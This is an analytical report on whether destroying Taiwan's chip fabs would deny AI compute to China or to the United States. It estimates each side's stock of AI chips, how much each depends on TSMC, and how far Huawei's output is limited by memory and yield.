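# Destroying Taiwan's Chip Factories to Deny Compute in US–China AI Competition

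## What is compute denial, and why would it involve Taiwan's fabs?

Compute denial is the attempt to keep a rival state from getting the computing power, or *compute*, it needs to train and run advanced AI systems. Compute comes mainly from AI chips, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend series, which run by the thousand in data centres. The United States has practised a peaceful form of compute denial since October 2022, when it began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China. According to *Securing the AGI Laurel*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, these export controls are more about holding down China's compute than about semiconductors themselves, while American industrial policy tries to raise America's own compute.

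In a war over Taiwan, one side might deny compute to the other by wrecking the island's chip factories, or *fabs*. One company, TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company), makes nearly all of the world's leading-edge AI chips, mostly in Taiwan, and China has vowed to bring the island under its control, by force if necessary. *Fab denial* means making Taiwan's fabs unusable so that an opponent cannot benefit from them. It is not obvious which side this would leave ahead, because the companies that buy most of TSMC's AI chips are American.

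### How an AI chip comes about

Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei all design AI chips. Designing a cutting-edge chip takes a year or longer, according to Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made*. The designers produce a set of files that describe the chip's physical layout. Most of them don't own a fab, so they send the files to a *foundry*, a company that makes chips designed by others. TSMC is the largest foundry, and SMIC is its main counterpart in mainland China.

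The foundry prints the design onto wafers, thin discs of very pure silicon, usually 300 millimetres across. A machine coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical and shines ultraviolet light onto it through a patterned mask, much like spraying paint through a stencil. Chemicals then etch away the material that the pattern leaves exposed, the fab adds another layer, and the cycle repeats. A modern chip takes hundreds of these steps, and a little contamination at any of them can spoil it. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML knows how to build. Finally, a saw cuts the wafer into small rectangles called dies. The dies that matter here are *logic dies*, which do the arithmetic in an AI chip.

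A logic die needs memory beside it to be useful for modern AI. *High-bandwidth memory* (HBM) is stacked memory that keeps the processor from spending much of its time waiting for data. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make most of it and ship it to TSMC. TSMC then joins the processor and memory into one finished chip, a step called *advanced packaging*, by placing the logic die and memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains that ordinary packaging cannot make the connections dense enough. Other firms mount the finished chips on circuit boards, build the boards into servers and install the servers in data-centre racks.

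Taiwan therefore does two steps in the middle of a long chain, fabrication and packaging, while the designs, the memory, much of the machinery and most of the data centres are elsewhere. Losing either step stops the finished product. If TSMC lost its packaging lines but kept its fabs, it could make logic dies but couldn't turn them into AI chips. A foundry abroad that learned to make the dies would also need somewhere to package them.

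### Stock and flow

A country's *stock* of compute is what it has already installed, and its *flow* is what new chips add each year. Fabs produce only the flow. The usual unit for both is the H100-equivalent, which is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that the world's stock had passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026.

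A hypothetical country has 10 million H100-equivalents installed and expects another 15 million from Taiwan over the coming year. That growth is based on the real trend. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that the capacity added each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, which is roughly two and a half times a year. If the Taiwanese fabs burned down, the country would still have its 10 million, in data centres an ocean away, running the same models as the day before. A year later it would still have about 10 million instead of 25 million, because the chips for the other 15 million would never have been made.

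Deliveries would not stop immediately. Epoch AI estimates that foundries make the logic dies roughly 16 weeks before a chip ships and package them roughly 8 weeks before. If only the fabs were destroyed, the packaging lines could keep working on finished dies, and chips might keep arriving for nearly four months, or about two months if the packaging lines were destroyed too. These figures are generous because they assume that half-finished chips survive the war and can leave the island.

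Wear and tear would do little to shrink the stock of installed chips in the first year or two. A typical chip probably lasts between three and six years, according to Epoch AI, and most installed chips are young. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the last two years of shipments account for a large majority of all compute. Chips also stay in use for the most demanding work after a successor appears. The median gap between a leading chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it has been 3.9 years. A country that lost its supply of new chips would therefore keep a working AI industry, but one frozen near its present size. Because the stock has been growing fast, the freeze would mean giving up a lot of additional compute.

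### Where the idea came from

The best-known proposal is *Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris, 2021), published in November 2021 in the US Army War College's journal *Parameters*. It called for a "targeted scorched-earth strategy" in which Taiwan and the United States would threaten to destroy TSMC's facilities if China invaded, perhaps through an automatic mechanism triggered by a confirmed invasion. The United States and its allies would take in the engineers. The article cited Sweden as a precedent, because it had made a similar threat about its iron mines to deter Nazi Germany. The idea reached a much wider public in March 2023 through Robert O'Brien, a former national security adviser to Donald Trump. Semafor's *The U.S. would destroy Taiwan’s chip plants if China invades* (2023) reports that he said the United States and its allies would never let the factories fall into Chinese hands,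 and compared the case with Britain's destruction of the French fleet after France surrendered to Germany. He did not say that a plan existed. Asked whether the plants would really be gone, he answered, "I can't imagine they'd be intact." A Taiwanese commentary, 蕃新聞's *戰時會摧毀台積電的是美國？還是中共？* (2026), reports that he later insisted three times that only the Chinese Communist Party would destroy TSMC. This is thin evidence that he retracted his remark, but it is a reason not to treat the remark as a statement of American policy.

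The early arguments for destroying the fabs were economic, and McKinney and Harris do not mention AI. They wanted deterrence by punishment, which means making a conquest do the attacker more harm than it was worth, rather than making it fail. The punishment would be an economic crisis on the mainland. They noted that only 6 percent of the chips used in China in 2020 were Chinese-made and that TSMC was China's most important supplier, so they expected its high-tech industries to come to a halt in the middle of a war. In a podcast about the article, McKinney granted that the world economy would suffer too, but thought China would bear most of the economic costs. O'Brien feared that if China captured the fabs, it would be "like the new OPEC of silicon chips".

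The critics answered in the same terms. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* objected that China wanted Taiwan long before anyone made semiconductors there, so destroying the chip industry would do little to restrain it, and that threatening to do so gave Beijing propaganda material and hurt Taiwanese morale. It also argued that force was unnecessary because the fabs need American and allied machinery, parts and servicing, which Washington could withhold. Taiwan's intelligence chief, Chen Ming-tong, had made a similar point in October 2022, saying that China might get the golden hen, but the hen would lay no golden eggs. The points about Beijing's motives and Taiwanese morale have little to do with compute. The dependence on foreign machinery and servicing is more relevant, because destroying a captured fab denies China compute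 only if China could have run it.

AI was a minor part of the discussion at first, though insideHPC, a trade publication on supercomputing, observed in January 2022 that the threatened fabs made processors for AI. It became central later, as the number of chips needed for a single model multiplied. CSIS puts the training of GPT-4 at about 25,000 GPUs and cites expert estimates that one frontier model could take millions by 2030. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, now describes Taiwan as the centre of the US–China contest for AI supremacy because that contest depends on advanced chips. Burning the fabs would hurt nearly everybody economically, but a competition for compute depends largely on how much each side has relative to the other, so an act that hurts both can still leave one better placed. Strategists have also begun to connect the fabs with Mutual Assured AI Malfunction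 (MAIM), a proposed deterrence regime in which a state that bids for AI dominance expects rivals to sabotage its project.

### Three ways to lose the fabs

The scorched-earth proposal covers only one way the fabs could be lost, in which the United States or Taiwan destroys them to keep them from China.

China could also destroy the fabs, to stop their chips from reaching America. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argues that AI depends on a physical place that Chinese missiles could easily destroy "even without an invasion". He thinks that if the United States approached a monopoly on AI that gave it an unassailable military advantage, China's best strategy would be to put TSMC out of operation. A blockade would also cut off the supply of chips, but it would leave the fabs intact. It would stop finished chips from leaving Taiwan and keep out the memory that TSMC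 needs to finish them. The fabs could start up again once the blockade ended.

The fabs could also be lost in a war without anyone deciding to destroy them. TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, expects that a war would destroy the company along with everything else, according to an American television interview quoted by 蕃新聞. Even undamaged plants could stop working. Fortune (2023) quotes an assessment that keeping them running without imported goods, materials and maintenance would be "extraordinarily difficult", and a war would interrupt all of those. In The Western Journal's *A China-Taiwan War Could Bring The Global Economy to Its Knees*, Victor Shih, a political scientist at the University of California, says he thinks fighting across the strait would immediately suspend, and might destroy, 60 to 70 percent of the world's semiconductor production. The Western Journal is a partisan outlet and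 Shih offers no model for the number, but the mechanism is hard to dispute. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, an essay on AI strategy, likewise predicts that the United States would lose Taiwan's output for at least as long as a conflict lasts.

These cases would at first look the same to an American AI company. Each is a *cutoff*, the end of Taiwanese chip deliveries to the United States and its allies, whether caused by blockade, capture or destruction. They differ in which side made the choice and what that side would have faced if it had left the fabs alone.

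### Destruction against peace, destruction against capture

The buyer in the earlier example, with 10 million H100-equivalents and 15 million on order, might have a rival that has 2 million installed, makes 1 million a year in its own fabs and buys nothing from Taiwan. After a year, the two would compare as follows, in millions of H100-equivalents. The numbers are again invented, and they ignore chips still in the pipeline.

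| What happens to Taiwan's fabs | Buyer | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Peace: they go on supplying the buyer | 25 | 3 |
| They are destroyed | 10 | 3 |
| The rival captures them and runs them at full output | 10 | 18 |

If the fabs are destroyed, the buyer gets 15 million fewer chips than it would in peace, and the rival's supply doesn't change. The buyer's lead shrinks from about eight to one to about three to one. Compared with capture, destruction leaves the buyer's supply unchanged, because it would have lost those chips anyway, and the rival gets 15 million fewer. The buyer then keeps a lead instead of falling behind. So someone who says destroying the fabs would help China and someone who says it would preserve America's lead can both have their arithmetic right, because the first is comparing destruction with peace and the second is comparing it with capture.

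The right row to start from depends on who is deciding and when. An American or Taiwanese decision to demolish the fabs would come when an invasion was succeeding. Peace would no longer be possible, so destruction should be compared with capture. A Chinese leader considering a strike before any war would compare destruction with peace, in which the buyer still receives chips. McKinney and Harris's threat is also aimed at a Chinese leader in peacetime, who would have to weigh peace against an invasion that ends in ruined fabs. In the table, the buyer loses most of its growth in that outcome and the rival loses no compute, so the threat would be counterproductive as a deterrent based on compute alone. McKinney and Harris's own argument avoids this problem because the China they described bought heavily from TSMC and feared for its whole economy.

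The table's result depends mostly on two entries, and both are exaggerated. The real China gets some Taiwanese-made AI chips, both bought and smuggled, so destroying the fabs would reduce its supply even compared with peace. The 18 million figure assumes the rival would run the captured fabs as well as TSMC does, which hardly anyone expects. If Chen is right that captured fabs would produce no chips, that figure falls to 3 million, the capture row becomes identical to the destruction row, and destroying the fabs denies the rival nothing.

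## How much does each side's AI computing depend on Taiwan?

The United States leads China in compute by more than the buyer in the invented example led its rival. At the end of 2025, the world had about 20 million H100-equivalents of AI compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes over 70 percent of it to five American companies: Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. Google alone owned about 5 million. All Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent, or a little more than 1 million, and their share had been shrinking.

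### Counting China's compute

The 5 percent leaves out chips smuggled into China and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, includes both and estimates a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. About 1.8 million of these are in China and 1 million are abroad. A second ChinaTalk writer separately estimated the total from the compute that Chinese models would need and got nearly the same number. The agreement is reassuring, although the first writer is only confident of being right within an order of magnitude.

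Other methods give results in between. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports an estimate from customs records that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share at about 11 percent when measured by electric power, presumably because Chinese-owned chips do less computing per watt. ChinaTalk's total would be about 14 percent of the world's compute. So China's share is somewhere between about 5 and 14 percent, depending on what one counts.

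The H100-equivalent is also a rough unit, because it measures only a chip's rated peak arithmetic speed and leaves out memory and software. Nvidia's H20, designed for the Chinese market, counts as only about 0.15 of an H100, yet ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 at running trained models because it moves data to and from memory so quickly. Huawei's chips probably deliver less in practice than their rating suggests, because their software is less mature than Nvidia's.

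The American side is easier to count. OpenAI and Anthropic own little of the compute they use, but they rent it mostly from American cloud companies, so it is still US-aligned. Subtracting the chips that Chinese companies own and those smuggled into China from the world's 20 million leaves about 18 million. A few of these belong to companies in countries that might stay neutral in a war. Epoch AI's sales estimates for individual chips typically have a 90 percent interval spanning a factor of two, which is far too small to erase the ten-to-one gap between the two sides.

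### New chips in 2026

The gap in new chips is even wider. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia would sell 5.9 million AI chips that year, equivalent to 23 million H100s. It expected Huawei, China's largest AI chip designer, to produce 1.5 million chips, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. That is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's compute, and at most 6 percent at the extremes of the estimate. Google's TPUs add several million H100-equivalents to the American total. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter, twice as much as in the second.

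Nvidia's 23 million and Google's two quarters add up to about 26 million. This should be an underestimate because it leaves out AMD, Amazon and the rest of Google's year, but two features of Nvidia's figure could make it too high. It includes the new Rubin chips, and Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had not booked any Rubin sales by the end of July, so part of the figure depends on the last months of the year. It also comes from a measure that takes account of 4-bit arithmetic, at which the newest Nvidia chips are especially fast. The stock figures count 8-bit operations, and Nvidia's figure would be somewhat lower on that measure.

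Even with a generous discount, one year of new chips would add roughly as much AI compute as existed worldwide at the end of 2025. A one-year cutoff would therefore deprive US-aligned developers of about as much compute as they had at the start of 2026.

### Taiwan's part in American AI chips

TSMC makes the logic dies for nearly all of these chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* tracks what the leading designers consume, measuring advanced logic in TSMC wafers and advanced packaging in units of CoWoS, TSMC's own packaging process. Most of the memory comes from South Korea, but the American supplier Micron makes its high-bandwidth memory in Japan and Taiwan.

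Nvidia, Google, AMD and OpenAI all rely on TSMC to make AI chips. Nvidia's Rubin dies come from TSMC's 3-nanometre process. Google gets its TPUs through Broadcom, which doesn't own a leading-edge fab and has TSMC make them. OpenAI designed its first chip, Jalapeño, with Broadcom and chose TSMC to make it. The servers that use these companies' chips also depend on Taiwan. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* counts 150 Taiwanese supply-chain partners for Vera Rubin, the platform built on Nvidia's Rubin chips. AMD's Helios system relies on ASE and Siliconware Precision to package and test chips, and on Wiwynn, Wistron and Inventec to build servers.

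An American AI company can therefore switch from Nvidia to Google or AMD, or design its own chip, and still depend on the same fabs. The growing number of chip designers gives buyers some bargaining power over Nvidia, but it does almost nothing to protect their chip supply from a war in Taiwan.

Many of the 150 partners supply parts or assembly that other companies could take over, and several of the big server makers have factories outside Taiwan, so the number of partners is a limited measure of dependence on Taiwan. Fabrication and packaging are much harder to replace. TSMC has begun making some AI dies in Arizona, but most fabrication and packaging still happens in Taiwan.

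### Is it 90 percent, 97 percent or all of them?

People often quote Taiwan's share of advanced chips as if it were its share of AI chips. Geopolitical Monitor's *East Asia Semiconductors Will Decide the Next US-China Arms Race* gives the usual figures, which are more than half of the world's semiconductors and about 90 percent of the most advanced ones. The most advanced chips include phone and laptop processors, some of which Samsung and Intel make in their own fabs. Lawfare makes a narrower claim, that "virtually all" of the chips behind the world's leading AI models come from Taiwan. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that Taiwan makes 97 percent of "high-end" chips, which could mean either advanced chips in general or AI chips in particular.

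Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 roughly support 97 percent as TSMC's share of the world's new AI compute. If Nvidia and Huawei were the only two suppliers, Nvidia would account for about 80 percent of the chips and 96 percent of the compute, because its chips are much more powerful. Including Google's TPUs would raise the compute share slightly. The 97 percent figure is a little high for Taiwan's share, because TSMC makes some chips in Arizona, and too high for advanced chips in general if the usual estimate of 90 percent is correct. Nearly all of the 3 or 4 percent of AI compute that TSMC doesn't supply is Chinese, so its share for US-aligned developers is close to 100 percent.

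### Where China gets its chips

China's compute has come from five sources, and they depend on Taiwan to very different degrees.

TSMC made practically all of the AI chips that Chinese companies bought legally. These companies bought nearly 200,000 of Nvidia's A100s before the United States restricted those chips in October 2022. Nvidia then designed the A800 and H800 for China, with slower connections between chips, and the United States restricted those a year later. The H20 came next, and Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million before sales stopped in April 2025. ChinaTalk puts all legal purchases, including a few from AMD, at about 460,000 H100-equivalents. It considers this its most reliable estimate because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue.

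Since then the two governments have taken turns blocking the trade. The United States lifted its restriction on the H20 in July 2025, and China then restricted imports itself. The United States later allowed exports of the H200, a much stronger chip, under licence. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*, an exporter has to show that the sale won't reduce the semiconductor capacity available to American customers, who need the same TSMC production lines. In May 2026 American officials approved H200 sales to ten Chinese firms, including Alibaba and ByteDance, but the news site Forkast reports that the deals then stalled while the firms waited for Chinese clearance. AI Central, a newsletter, describes a stalemate in which American rules required the chips to stay in China while Beijing told companies to use Nvidia chips only in their overseas operations. It also reports that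 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, confirmed in April that Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales to China. Neither outlet is a strong source, but their accounts are consistent and suggest that almost no H200s entered China legally for at least the first part of 2026.

Smuggling has been more productive. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. About 480,000 of these arrived in 2025. The estimate combines two methods:

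- The first starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege the diversion of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusts for false allegations and for smuggling that nobody has detected.
- The second multiplies the number of vendors on China's grey market by the amount each one probably sells.

The two methods gave estimates of 530,000 and 700,000. Most of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate, which Epoch AI thinks could be anywhere from 10 to 80 percent.

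Trade records suggest that smuggling volumes are large. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit trade, traced 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia worth only $13.4 million. But it counted only chips explicitly named in the available documents, and it says its findings almost certainly understate the trade. Most smuggled chips are Nvidia's, so they also depend on TSMC. If Taiwan stopped producing, smugglers could still divert existing chips, but they would be competing with buyers who could no longer get new ones.

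ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies also use about 1 million H100-equivalents in data centres abroad, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. Many are in Southeast Asia, including a large cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves ByteDance and Oracle. These are often the newest chips, which China can't legally import. Recent problems at two Chinese labs cast doubt on ChinaTalk's view that long distances would probably prevent Chinese labs from using these chips for large training runs. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on Chinese companies' access to advanced Nvidia chips overseas. Z.AI has since fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model, according to Hindustan Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift AI chip spending to Chinese alternatives*, which relays Reuters reporting. Moonshot AI has warned that its major releases could take more than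 a year instead of six months. Labs that used foreign chips only to serve customers would not have these problems.

Stan (2026) reported in *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* that China promised "necessary measures" in response to the new curbs. Whatever those measures are, rented compute would be a poor wartime asset for China because the chips are in other countries, often in data centres that American companies own or supply. The United States could try to cut off access without destroying any fabs.

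### Chinese designs made abroad, and the proposal to stop them

A Chinese company can also design its own AI chip and pay a foundry abroad to make it. The United States has tried to block this route for advanced chips with export controls. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) describes a "massive failure" of those controls in 2024, which it blames on TSMC's lack of basic due diligence. As a result, Huawei's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, contained TSMC logic dies, which a teardown found alongside memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had stockpiled both the dies and the memory, and Epoch AI expects it to use up the stockpile in 2026.

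By late 2026, Chinese designers had much less access to TSMC's advanced processes. The Hindustan Times reports that after the United States closed a compliance loophole, TSMC suspended some of their advanced orders and generally directed them to its 28- and 40-nanometre processes. Those processes are more than a decade old and of little use for competitive AI chips.

China may itself stop overseas chipmakers, including TSMC, from producing advanced chips designed by Chinese companies. The Business Times' *China considers tighter export controls on AI models and chips* (2026) relays a Financial Times report from July that the Ministry of Commerce had asked companies about a possible ban covering designs by Huawei, Alibaba, ByteDance and others. The ban could become part of China's catalogue of export-restricted technologies. Regulators had not made a decision, and Reuters could not immediately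 verify the report.

The Council on Foreign Relations takes the proposal as a sign that China already expects to build its AI industry without Taiwan's fabs. This is plausible, but the officials' reported aim was to keep Chinese technology out of Western hands, and a government could want that without having any view about a war. The ban would also hurt China less than it appears to, because Huawei already can't openly order from TSMC and American rules are pushing other Chinese designers out. It would mainly make the separation harder to reverse, since Alibaba and ByteDance couldn't go back to TSMC even if the United States eased its rules.

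The last source is domestic supply, meaning chips that Chinese foundries make on the mainland. Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents for 2026 are the largest part of it, but some of these chips contain dies that TSMC made in Taiwan. Epoch AI expects about 430,000 of Huawei's chips that year to be 910Cs. At ChinaTalk's conversion rate, these equal roughly 330,000 H100s, more than a third of Huawei's total. An unknown but possibly large number of the 910Cs contain TSMC dies. Destroying the fabs would not remove these dies, because they are already in China.

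### The Taiwanese share of each side's supply

Much of China's existing compute came from Taiwan. Of the 1.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk counts inside China, legally purchased and smuggled chips make up half, not counting any Huawei chips with TSMC dies. But legal purchases have nearly stopped and domestic production has grown, so China would lose less from a cutoff in 2026 than its past reliance on Taiwan suggests.

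This is true only of AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that China's economy as a whole is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as America's. A war could therefore hurt China more than America in cars, phones and factory equipment, but not in AI.

The table below compares the two sides in H100-equivalents. China's stock is about 1.2 million bought legally or made domestically, plus the 660,000 smuggled, and excludes compute rented abroad. Its additions are Huawei's estimated output for 2026 plus smuggling at the 2025 rate, because nobody has published a good estimate of smuggling for 2026. They exclude chips from smaller Chinese designers. The ranges reflect only the uncertainty about smuggling. The share passing through Taiwan counts only chips that would stop coming if the fabs stopped, so it excludes Huawei's stockpiled dies. On these numbers, the American side would end 2026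 with roughly 44 million H100-equivalents and China with a little over 3 million.

| | Stock, end of 2025 | Added in 2026 | Share of additions passing through Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-aligned companies | about 18 million | about 26 million | nearly all |
| China (chips on the mainland) | about 1.9 million (1.5–2.8 million) | about 1.4 million (1.1–2.2 million) | about a third (a fifth to three-fifths) |

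## How many AI chips could China make without Taiwan?

If Taiwan's fabs stopped, China would have to make nearly all of its new AI chips itself. In 2026, most would come from Huawei, which is expected to produce 1.5 million chips with the combined computing power of 880,000 H100s. That output depends partly on foreign dies and memory that Huawei stockpiled in earlier years. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for 80 percent of the AI compute China produces, so smaller designers such as Cambricon, Alibaba and Baidu probably add about a quarter to Huawei's compute total.

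Each of Huawei's current Ascend chips needs two working logic dies, a set of memory modules and a package to join them. Whichever of these is scarcest limits how many chips Huawei can make. If SMIC made enough dies for 10 million chips but Huawei had memory for only 1 million, Huawei could make only 1 million chips.

### Wafers and yield

China has a reasonable supply of wafers. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, estimated SMIC's advanced-chip capacity at nearly 50,000 wafers a month in 2025 and expected it to keep growing. Huawei is also expanding its own fabs, which The Decoder, citing SemiAnalysis, reports could match or exceed SMIC's capacity by 2026.

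Many of the dies on those wafers don't work. Defects land on a wafer more or less at random, so a large die is more likely to have one than a small die. If there are D defects per unit of area, the share of dies of area A with no defects is e^(−AD), so yield (the share of dies that work) falls exponentially as die area increases. Epoch AI gives the example of a Huawei phone chip that measures 137 square millimetres. If 70 percent of these chips work, the same defect density would leave only 12 percent of dies working at 800 square millimetres, which is close to the largest size anyone can print.

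Huawei seems to have designed its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, to lose fewer dies to defects. The Ascend 910C, its best chip of 2025, has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while the 950 has two of about 400. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's example, about 18 percent of the larger dies would work and about 35 percent of the smaller ones. More of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer, so one wafer would supply roughly 7 910Cs or 25 950s. Each 950 does only about two-thirds as much arithmetic as a 910C, but Huawei would still get more than twice as much computing power from each wafer.

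At 25 chips per wafer, 1.5 million chips would take 60,000 wafers a year, or 5,000 a month, which is about a tenth of SMIC's 2025 capacity. The example assumes a 70 percent yield, and SMIC doesn't publish its yields. Even if only 10 percent of the Ascend dies worked, 1.5 million chips would need fewer than 18,000 wafers a month. SMIC also has to make phone processors and other companies' AI chips, but wafers don't look like the main limit on Huawei's output.

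The weak point in this argument is SMIC's short track record. According to RAND, TSMC made about 3 million dies for Huawei's earlier chips, with the computing power of roughly 1 million H100s. SemiAnalysis counts 2.9 million, enough for 800,000 of the older Ascend 910Bs and a little over a million 910Cs. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025) suggests that TSMC may have made nearly all of the dies in those two chips, because Huawei's next design is less powerful. The Ascend 950 is therefore the first real test of whether SMIC can supply Huawei by itself, and Huawei began mass-producing one version of it only at the start of 2026.

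### Memory

High-bandwidth memory is much scarcer. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues had already identified it as the bottleneck in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* in September 2025. The United States restricted its sale to China in December 2024, but Chinese firms had a few months' warning and bought about 13 million stacks before the restrictions. Huawei is now using up the stockpile from those purchases.

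Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output by adding up the memory available for each type of chip. The compute column below uses Epoch AI's conversion method, and the sum is slightly under 880,000 because of rounding.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Lower-bandwidth memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | about 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled foreign HBM | 430,000 | about 330,000 |
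| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | about 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | about 40,000 |

Only about a sixth of the chips use Chinese HBM. Most of that comes from CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary computer memory. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026. Little of that increase reaches Huawei's 2026 chips, because a memory wafer takes about five months to end up in a finished Ascend. The chips Huawei completes in 2026 therefore contain memory that CXMT started between about August 2025 and July 2026, when its production was still small.

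Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 seems more likely to be too high than too low. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* concludes that no Chinese manufacturer can yet make HBM in volume. It notes that CXMT's prospectus lists no HBM project and that nobody has confirmed any production at XMC, a smaller company that Epoch AI counts as a second supplier. Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* reported in October 2026 that only 20 to 30 percent of CXMT's most advanced HBM was usable, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix, and that limited production would begin within two months. However, CXMT could be supplying an older type of HBM in the meantime, and Huawei doesn't say who makes its memory.

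The 950PR avoids the shortage by using slower memory. Huawei calls this memory its own HBM, but Epoch AI thinks it is closer to phone memory, partly because a purported photograph shows it too far from the logic dies to be HBM. CXMT makes phone memory in large quantities. The chip suits the first stage of running a model, reading the prompt, which involves a lot of arithmetic on each piece of data fetched from memory. It does worse at the second stage, writing the answer, which requires fetching the model's parameters from memory again and again. Huawei keeps its HBM for the 950DT, which has two and a half times the 950PR's memory bandwidth.

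Prices also suggest that memory is limiting production. Reuters reports that Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese designers raised their AI chip prices by 20 to 50 percent as memory costs held back output. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's chairmen, says the company has no plans for large-scale exports because it can't meet demand in China, according to Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*.

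Packaging is a smaller problem. Foreign chip companies have sent packaging work to Chinese firms such as JCET and Tongfu for decades, so China has the factories and the experience. Epoch AI assumes that 80 percent of Huawei's earlier AI chips survived packaging. Each failure wastes two good dies and a set of scarce memory. Failures will waste more with the Ascend 960, because Huawei plans to double its chips' performance using the same SMIC process and will have to put more silicon into each package. SMIC will also use more wafer area and lose more dies to defects for each chip.

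### From chips to compute

Nvidia adds roughly 25 times as much new compute as Huawei, partly because it makes about four times as many chips and partly because its chips are more powerful. The average Nvidia chip equals about 3.9 H100s, and the average Huawei Ascend equals about 0.6. The gap between the companies' best chips is similar for now. Nvidia's B300 can do 13.5 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second, and Huawei's Ascend 950 can do 2 quadrillion. Nvidia's newer Rubin chips will widen that gap to about 17.5 to 1 by 2027.

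Nvidia's lead is smaller in memory bandwidth. If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, Nvidia's 2026 output would have nearly 200 times the arithmetic capacity of Huawei's but only 71 times the bandwidth. Bandwidth often limits how fast a model can answer users, so Huawei's Ascend chips would be more useful for that work than their total in H100-equivalents suggests.

Huawei's Ascend chips are probably less useful for training. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, researchers at the Chinese lab DeepSeek found that the Ascend 910C performs 60 percent as well as an H100, although its rated speed is closer to 80 percent of the H100's. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek also tried to train its R2 model on Ascends, couldn't complete a training run even with Huawei's engineers on hand, and went back to Nvidia. Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them, up to 8,192 in its newest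 system. This can work well for some tasks, but Huawei hasn't published measurements of how fast distant chips in the system can exchange data.

### Why the estimates differ

Forecasts of Huawei's output have a poor record. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department said China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. People familiar with Huawei's plans said the company would make 300,000 to 400,000. The Council on Foreign Relations used 400,000 as its median case and 800,000 as a "very aggressive" one. Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei made 800,000 in 2025.

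The 2025 output doesn't show that Chinese factories did twice as well as expected, because much of it used TSMC dies and Korean memory. A forecast of only what China could make for itself would have been much lower. The estimates for 2026 also differ in whether they count only what China can make for itself. In the table, the compute figures for the Council on Foreign Relations and the last two rows were calculated from the published chip counts.

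| Estimate for Huawei in 2026 | Chips | H100-equivalents | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council on Foreign Relations, aggressive | 2 million | about 1.3 million | not estimated separately |
| Epoch AI | 1.5 million | 880,000 | all sources |
| Council on Foreign Relations, median | 1 million | about 640,000 | not estimated separately |
| Epoch AI, without foreign memory | 990,000 | about 500,000 | Chinese, both kinds |
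| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | 240,000 | about 120,000 | Chinese HBM |

The Council on Foreign Relations started from public estimates of chip numbers and assumed that production would grow. Its aggressive case requires Huawei to find memory for 2 million chips, which would mean more smuggling or many more chips with slower memory. Epoch AI's method is better for thinking about a cutoff because it allows one source of memory to be removed from the estimate. Without foreign memory, about 500,000 H100-equivalents remain. The dies in these chips should also be Chinese, because TSMC's were for the older 910 series.

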